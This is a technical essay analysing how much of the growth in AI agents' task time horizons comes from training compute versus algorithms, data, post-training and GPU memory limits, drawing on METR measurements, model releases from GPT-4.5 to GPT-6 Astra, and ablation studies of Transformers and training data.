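The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves are a better check because some came out as late as March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit for these models, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This result is hard to reconcile with algorithms becoming 3.5 times as efficient every year on every kind of task, because a model could then match the old limit after a year with less than a third of the compute. Recent progress in open models may instead have been concentrated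 in skills that post-training develops well.

A comparison with models that had no post-training supports the same conclusion. They already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training seems to add little knowledge but greatly improve mathematics and instruction following. It does not replace pretraining, though, since the limit in mathematics rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

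At a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and the limit on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this improvement probably came from more training compute, because a developer can train a model of the same size on much more text.

None of the six benchmarks requires an agent to complete a long task with tools, so the study does not measure time horizons. Like the mathematics benchmark, METR's tasks require many dependent steps and have results that a program can check. If time horizons follow the same pattern as mathematics scores, pretraining compute alone will predict them poorly, and improvements in post-training will matter a great deal. The study's compute figures exclude post-training, so some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from using more compute at that stage.

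### Releases in which one factor changed most

Some releases come closer to an experiment because one factor changed much more than the others. Even for these models, there is little evidence on compute, and most of it is outside estimates. A dash in the table means there is no figure to compare.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | What the developer disclosed about training compute | Outside estimate |
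|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | – | One cluster was not enough | About 10 times GPT-4's pretraining |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | – | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | Most 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP | Probably under 10^26 FLOP |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 16 hours | – | Around 10^27 FLOP (speculative) |
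| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a work week | – | About 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

OpenAI tried two ways of improving its models at almost the same time. For GPT-4.5, it used much more pretraining than for GPT-4, about ten times as much according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company had to train across several clusters to get enough compute. For o1 and o3, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason at length before answering.

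Pretraining loss helps separate the two approaches. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI publishing its own losses. The losses and capability scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The scores use Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the time horizons are METR's, from its original task suite.

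| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | about 9 minutes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 92 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | – |

From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew about tenfold while pretraining loss hardly changed, so better pretraining can't explain much of the increase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain in capability to reinforcement learning. However, o1 and o3 also compute for longer on each task, and equal losses don't prove that the models share the same pretrained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

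GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss in the table, yet it scored below both o1 and o3. METR's log of new measurements does not include it, so only the general score is available. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its extra pretraining compute would predict. But the gain was smaller than the gain from reinforcement learning, and it was expensive. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

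### GPT-5 and the models that stayed near GPT-4's compute

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company got more from improving post-training on a smaller model. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could triple post-training while adding very little to total compute. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match what had previously required $200 million of pretraining. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

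OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments to do so before competitors moved ahead.

Grok 4 may be the best comparison for GPT-5, because xAI released it only a month earlier, which left little time for algorithms in general to improve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that on METR's original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, Grok 4's was 1 hour 50 minutes and o3's was 1 hour 32 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, it probably also used less than Grok 4. The difference between the horizons of GPT-5 and Grok 4 is small compared with METR's margins of error, but there is no sign that the larger training run gave Grok 4 an advantage.

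GPT-5's lead over its predecessor is smaller on another benchmark. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks, estimates 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 11.8 hours for o3-pro, a version of o3 that computes for longer. The uncertainty intervals of the two estimates overlap heavily. These horizons are much longer than METR's for the same generation of models, so they are useful only for comparing models within the benchmark.

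GPT-5 was unusual for OpenAI but less so for the industry. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

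This considerably reduces the share of past growth attributable to compute. On METR's enlarged suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3, a factor of about 35. With an elasticity of 0.454, three times the compute would lengthen the horizon by about 65%, which is 14% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Even the regression's inflated slope of 0.694 would raise that share to only 22%. If compute had grown at the yearly rate used for the even split, o3 would have had about 17 times GPT-4's compute.

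The 14% share for compute is probably an underestimate for this period. Much of the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to o3 was below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length, so the elasticity may have been higher than 0.454. Doubling the elasticity would raise compute's share to 28%, still well below half.

These shares cover only the compute for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. A smaller final run is compatible with the idea that better algorithms depend on having chips for experiments.

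Chinese companies have had fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so their open-weight models, which anyone can download, also help test how far better methods can make up for less compute. The Qwen2 72B comparison suggests that they largely can over a year or two. DeepSeek-R1's place above the line through the earlier GPT models supports this, although its reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference. METR has also added DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to its series. However, a small training run may depend on compute that someone else used. Epoch AI points out that a developer can use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, and that it's unclear whether to count the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's total.

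### Compute and horizons in 2026

Pretraining has since become a more important source of progress again. OpenAI's losses, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better methods could each have caused this, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which did.

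Training compute has probably contributed to the longer time horizons of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI had predicted that the GPT-6 generation would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and its estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is now the highest in its database. That is close to the 10^27 FLOP that Transformer calculates GPT-5 would have needed for pretraining if it had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week.

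Anthropic's disclosure suggests the opposite. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms and said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish did not say which models were below 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were, and notes that the statement does not rule out that the Mythos and Fable models used more.

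These figures allow a rough check on the 2025 regression, whose extrapolated line reaches tasks that take a person 100 years at 10^35 FLOP. The same line gives a horizon of about half an hour at 10^26 FLOP and about two and a half hours at GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. If Nesov is right about Claude Opus 4.6's training compute, its 12-hour horizon is more than 20 times as long as the line implies, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about 10 times as long. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 16 times as long as the line implies, although METR measured it on a revised set of tasks. The horizon for a given amount of training compute has therefore grown to roughly 10 to 20 times what the regression gave.

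The timing of progress at the two companies also suggests that methods mattered. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An industry-wide increase in chips would more likely have affected both companies at once. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's progress sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. But Anthropic may also have obtained large amounts of compute later than OpenAI did, and AI coding agents, which were good enough to help with research by late 2025, may have contributed.

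Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest recent candidate for a jump in time horizon that came from size. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It gave no exact figure because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. The interval lies entirely within the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The 80% horizon is more informative because METR has more tasks of that length. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of the release, reports that it rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes, a factor of 2.7.

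The same analysis first estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 87 hours from its capability score, before METR had published its result. That estimate was well above the top of METR's interval for the early version. General scores are therefore a poor substitute for measured horizons when models change quickly, which is also a reason for caution about the comparison with GPT-4.5.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of compute. Leaked information also described a new class of models larger than Opus. If Opus 4.6 used 10^26 FLOP and Mythos Preview used 10^27, an elasticity of 0.454 would predict a horizon 2.8 times as long, almost exactly the increase METR found in the 80% horizon. The match is weak evidence because neither Anthropic nor anyone outside it has confirmed either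 compute figure. Opus 4.6 might have used much less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case compute alone would predict a larger increase than METR found.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human research, but it has withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose capability scores returned to the earlier trend. This would make sense if Mythos Preview led because of its size, but Anthropic may also have made the research advance too late to use it in Opus 4.7.

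## Experiments on where algorithmic progress comes from

Released models differ in too many ways to show which improvements made training more efficient. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training small models and changing one thing at a time. Their experiments suggest that most changes to the design of language models have helped only a little, while a few have helped more as training runs grew. Since 2019, better data has probably mattered more than better designs, at least for small models. But the gains measured so far are too small to explain how fast time horizons have grown since 2024.

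### Estimating the rate of progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking the training compute needed to reach it. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year, or 22,000 times over the whole period. The rate was always uncertain, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, uses updated data to give a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

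A newer estimate uses the method behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* sets how much compute helps and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Raising capability that much through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so training became about six times as efficient each year.

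This figure is as sensitive to *k* as Whitfill and colleagues' result was to the compute elasticity. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains per year, while Llama 3.1, with a lower *k*, gives a 20-fold gain. Allowing for uncertainty within each generation, the estimates range from no progress to a 50-fold gain per year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, a sign that each trend depends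 on only a few models.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range that covers these estimates, a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

### Why the estimates disagree

Scher's estimate is high partly because it measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Developers can train a small model on a larger model's output (distillation), and the estimate doesn't include the larger model's compute. Progress at the frontier may be slower, since nobody has a better model to copy. Scher's estimate also includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, and developers may have trained newer models on more benchmark-style questions.

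Matching estimates may measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also reports that efficiency improves about threefold a year, but it derives this figure from the falling price of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The figure provides little information about the cost of training models.

Another weakness of the 2024 estimate is that it assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The assumption is wrong. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after allowing for developer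 and release period, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. With differences that large, a few unusual models can easily distort a yearly trend.

### Removing and restoring innovations

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations that add up to a 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all current language models use. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, often an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error.

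| Part of the model or its training | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|
| How the model rescales its internal values | 1.87 times |
| The procedure that adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 times |
| How the model represents word order | 1.44 times |
| The function that each unit applies to its input | 1.17 times |
| How the size of training steps changes over time | less than 1.05 times |

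When the researchers put back older versions of everything in the table except the parameter-adjusting procedure, efficiency fell 1.33-fold with the changes made together, while the results of the separate experiments implied a 3.55-fold loss. An old part seems to work worse in a modern model than it did alongside the other parts of its time, so combining the results of single-part experiments exaggerates progress.

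They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token) raised the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is still almost 300 times larger.

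The size of the models explains much of the shortfall. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each series with the formula

*L* − 1.9 = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer benefits more from extra compute and its lead keeps growing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, but 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. According to these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

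The Transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's. Those smaller innovations therefore help about equally across the range of sizes tested.

The benefit of balancing model size against the amount of training text also depends on scale. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the Chinchilla paper's formula instead of testing it. Their figure assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, but for many models only the developer knows whether that is true.

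The researchers then extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

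Two innovations that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. The share from all scale-dependent innovations may be higher, because the remaining 12% includes mixture of experts, which the calculation treats as a fixed doubling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

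The total is uncertain because it applies results from very small models to training runs with roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain in every variation. LSTMs are also hard to compare fairly, since few researchers have worked out how best to train large ones.

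### The same idea on a larger cluster

If a method helps more at larger scales, a company can appear to improve its algorithms just by buying chips. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 in small training runs and 30 in large ones. A company uses the method in a small run, then uses it again five years later in a run with 1,000 times as much compute, having discovered nothing else. The method's efficiency gain over the old one has risen from 3-fold to 30-fold, so a study of the two models would record tenfold algorithmic progress.

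Effective compute has grown 10,000-fold, with a factor of 1,000 from the larger cluster and a factor of 10 from "algorithms". On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a quarter of that growth, even though it would not have happened without the larger cluster. The old idea still mattered, because without it effective compute would have grown only 1,000-fold.

Forethought gives a real counterpart to this example, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the compute that developers actually had, but the same innovations would have raised it only 155-fold if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP.

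This does not prove that progress would have been that slow if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they might have tried to make small runs more productive, as academic groups already do to some extent.

Scale-dependent methods also explain less of the growth in time horizons than of algorithmic progress since 2012. METR's trend starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest gain in the table, from the Transformer design, came before the trend began, except for any part that came from later growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts becomes 63% more efficient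 each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

Training compute grew too little after GPT-4 for methods whose benefit increases with compute to explain much of the growth in task horizons. Horizons grew about 35-fold from GPT-4 to o3, while most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Even if a method's benefit grew as quickly with compute as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a threefold increase in compute would raise that benefit by only about 50%.

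### Better data as the main source of progress

Epoch AI argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress probably comes from better data. Ho's best guess is that overall efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have fairly similar designs, so design changes alone can hardly explain such a large gain.

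In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes this almost entirely to data. Developers once trained models mostly on ordinary web pages, but they now use large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions, and pay experts to write examples. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

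Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows that the right data can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. This example doesn't show how much better data has contributed to progress overall, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill.

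Millidge acknowledged having no detailed evidence and suggested testing this by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was OLMo 2's recipe and text from across the web that an automated filter had selected for its usefulness in training.

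At the largest scale Patel and Han tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. When they changed both together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, compared with the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The result supports Millidge, but it depends heavily on the test. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. One of their text collections, the Pile, includes code, scientific papers and court opinions. It did worse than the older collection of web pages, but might well have done better on a programming test. The best data for these benchmarks may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that debugs software.

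Data selection may also matter less in large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of that sample. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after many passes through it. Large models seem able to learn from poor text without learning less from better text.

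Today's largest models probably haven't reached that point for the whole web. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive might start to work better than using a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The benefit of filtering could shrink well before then. Their experiments don't cover artificially generated text or examples written by experts, which could remain valuable at any scale.

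Better recipes probably also contributed more than the 3.7-fold gain suggests. Patel and Han argue that many design changes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, because they kept those runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. Small models have few of these problems, so experiments on them measure little or none of this benefit.

### From test scores to time horizons

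None of these experiments measured time horizons. A model with 29 million parameters cannot do METR's tasks, so researchers measured how well it predicts text, and Patel and Han used simple questions. Any conclusion about horizons depends on how these scores relate to performance on long tasks.

Ho and colleagues provide one such link, although it uses the scores of finished models. Their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (*R*² = 0.85). Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, of which better algorithms and data accounted for about 0.3, or just over half. If the link holds, these improvements would triple the horizon each year even with no growth in training compute. The share is close to the even split from Whitfill and colleagues' model, but could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths because *k* is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability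 in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a software share of 46%, but takes it from Whitfill and colleagues, so it adds no independent support.

Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro to training compute. But their comparison starts with Llama 2 70B as the best model of its period, although the much larger GPT-4 came out in the same year. It ends with GPT-4.5, which had a lower capability score than o1 despite an exceptionally large pretraining run. Both choices make compute look more important. Better training methods also have less room to raise scores on a knowledge test. Mertens and colleagues also found 11-fold shared algorithmic progress on difficult mathematics, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

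The small-scale experiments can also be compared with the efficiency gain that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from time horizons, about 3.5 times a year. Over six years, that would compound to roughly 1,800 times, far more than the 15 times that Patel and Han measured. On a logarithmic scale, the public recipes and data would account for 36% of the larger gain.

The gap is smaller if compute lengthens horizons more than Whitfill and colleagues estimated. The *Rosetta Stone* results imply an average compute elasticity of about 0.62 instead of 0.454. With that value and the original seven-month doubling time, the required gain falls to about 1.8 times a year, or 30 times over six years. The measured gain of 15 times is about four-fifths of that on a logarithmic scale.

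The faster growth since 2024 is much harder to explain this way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, efficiency must rise about 11-fold each year even with the higher elasticity. Some of that could come from methods that work only at large scale, or from data that companies keep private. The experiments also leave out post-training and the extra computation that newer models use on each task, both of which grew quickly over the same period.

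## What GPU memory and larger clusters make possible

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the small training experiments leave out, both require a model to generate a lot of text. GPU memory limits how much text a cluster can generate and how long each piece can be. Simple arithmetic gives fairly close estimates of these limits, and so of what companies could do at a given time. The first reasoning models came out before companies had many of the systems with the most memory. Better attention methods have also done at least as much as new chips to make long contexts practical.

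### The memory a long context needs

A Transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which combine information from earlier tokens. For each of those tokens, a head uses two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the chips don't have to recompute them for every new token. The number of bytes per token is

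2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value, and the head size is the length of each list.

With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which has 72 billion parameters. A context of 131,072 tokens therefore needs about 43 GB. The weights take another 144 GB at 2 bytes each, although all contexts on a machine can share one copy.

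NVIDIA's H200, a chip for AI data centres, has 141 GB of memory, and a server with eight of them has 1.1 TB. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 newer chips closely enough for them to work almost like a single large one, with 13.4 TB in total. Its successor, the GB300 NVL72, has 20 TB. The last two columns of the table are calculated from NVIDIA's specifications without setting aside memory for other working data, so real systems hold somewhat fewer contexts.

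| System | GPU memory | Memory bandwidth | 131,072-token contexts that fit beside the weights | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0 | 29 ms |
| Server with eight H200s | 1.1 TB | 38 TB/s | 22 | 29 ms |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 308 | 23 ms |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 462 | 35 ms |

The weights alone are slightly too large to fit in one H200's memory. Storing each weight in 1 byte instead of 2 would leave room for one full-length context.

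The rack's advantage is greater for larger models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB for its weights at 2 bytes each, and Zhao and colleagues report that its cache takes 0.52 MB per token, or 68 GB for a full context. The eight-chip server has room for 4 such contexts, and the GB200 rack for 186. The rack has nine times as many chips but holds more than 40 times as many contexts, because the weights fill most of the server and only a small part of the rack.

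Most of the recent increase in memory came from connecting more chips. A server with eight H100s, the chip before the H200, has 640 GB. The GB200 rack has 21 times as much because it has nine times as many chips, each with 2.3 times the memory. Zhao and colleagues note that the capacity of this kind of memory typically grows by less than 50% a year.

### Why generating text leaves most of a chip idle

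A chip has to read a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. When a model is pretraining or processing a user's prompt, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can apply each weight to thousands of tokens after reading it once. But when a model generates text, it needs each token before it can work out the next, so the chip must read the weights again for every new token. It performs only about two operations for each byte of weights it reads, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

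SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on its specification page *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The chip's memory supplies 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it could perform 412 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a single piece of text takes only about two operations per byte, which is less than 0.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls today's AI chips "a mismatch" for generation and recommends improving memory and networks instead.

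Generating many texts at once is efficient because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each text has its own KV cache, which must fit in memory and be read at every step. Memory capacity therefore limits how many texts a system can generate together, and bandwidth limits how fast. When an H200 server's memory is full, reading it all takes 29 milliseconds, so each text can grow by at most about 35 tokens a second. A GB200 rack can generate 14 times as many texts of the same length without slowing down.

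NVIDIA's projections show the same difference between generation and training. The company expects the GB200 rack to generate text from very large models 30 times as fast as H100 servers, but to train them only 4 times as fast. These are marketing figures for conditions that NVIDIA chose, and part of the gain comes from lower-precision numbers. Even so, the two speedups would be closer if the rack mainly added computing power.

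### What this means for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts. NVIDIA describes about 1.2 million attempts of around 10,000 tokens each for its Nemotron 3 Super model, or about 12 billion tokens in total. Because the model has to generate this text, reinforcement learning uses a cluster much less efficiently than pretraining does.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, estimated the difference GPU memory makes in the comments on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. His example is a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 250 billion are active for each token. At 1 byte per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. Four H200 servers can hold the weights and the caches for 200 attempts, assuming 10 GB per cache.

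Reading all this takes about 25 milliseconds, and each token passes through the four servers in turn, so each attempt grows by about 10 tokens a second. Nesov raises this to 40 by assuming speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens using little compute and the model checks them together. The 200 attempts then produce 8,000 tokens a second. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that takes 4 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 12% of the 32 × 10^15 the 32 chips can perform. Nesov compares this with 40% for pretraining.

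The hardware figures are sound. NVIDIA lists nearly 2 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second for an H200, but that figure relies on a shortcut for data with many zeros. Without the shortcut, the speed is half as high, which is what Nesov assumes. At full bandwidth, 32 chips can read 4 TB in 26 milliseconds, though real systems are slightly slower. The 40% figure for pretraining is a rule of thumb, not a measurement.

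The assumptions about the model and software are much less certain. The table changes them while keeping the rest of Nesov's calculation.

| Assumptions | Share of arithmetic capacity used |
|---|---|
| Nesov's | 12% |
| Compared with the chips' 8-bit speed | 6% |
| No speculative decoding | 3% |
| No speculative decoding, on one GB200 rack | 14% |
| 43 GB of cache per attempt instead of 10 GB | 3% |
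| 3.5 GB of cache per attempt instead of 10 GB | 36% |

The last two rows use cache sizes of real models. An attempt's cache takes up 43 GB if the attempt fills a 131,072-token context in Qwen 2.5 72B, and 3.5 GB if it is 50,000 tokens long and the model stores its cache as compactly as DeepSeek-V3. The gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining can therefore be very large or nearly disappear, depending on the attempts' length and the model's design. The 12% is a reasonable estimate for one set of conditions, but not for every company.

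In the two rows without speculative decoding, the rack produces about 11 times as many tokens per chip as the H200 servers, although each of its chips performs only about 2.5 times as many operations per second. The calculation ignores the time chips spend exchanging data, so the real gain is probably smaller.

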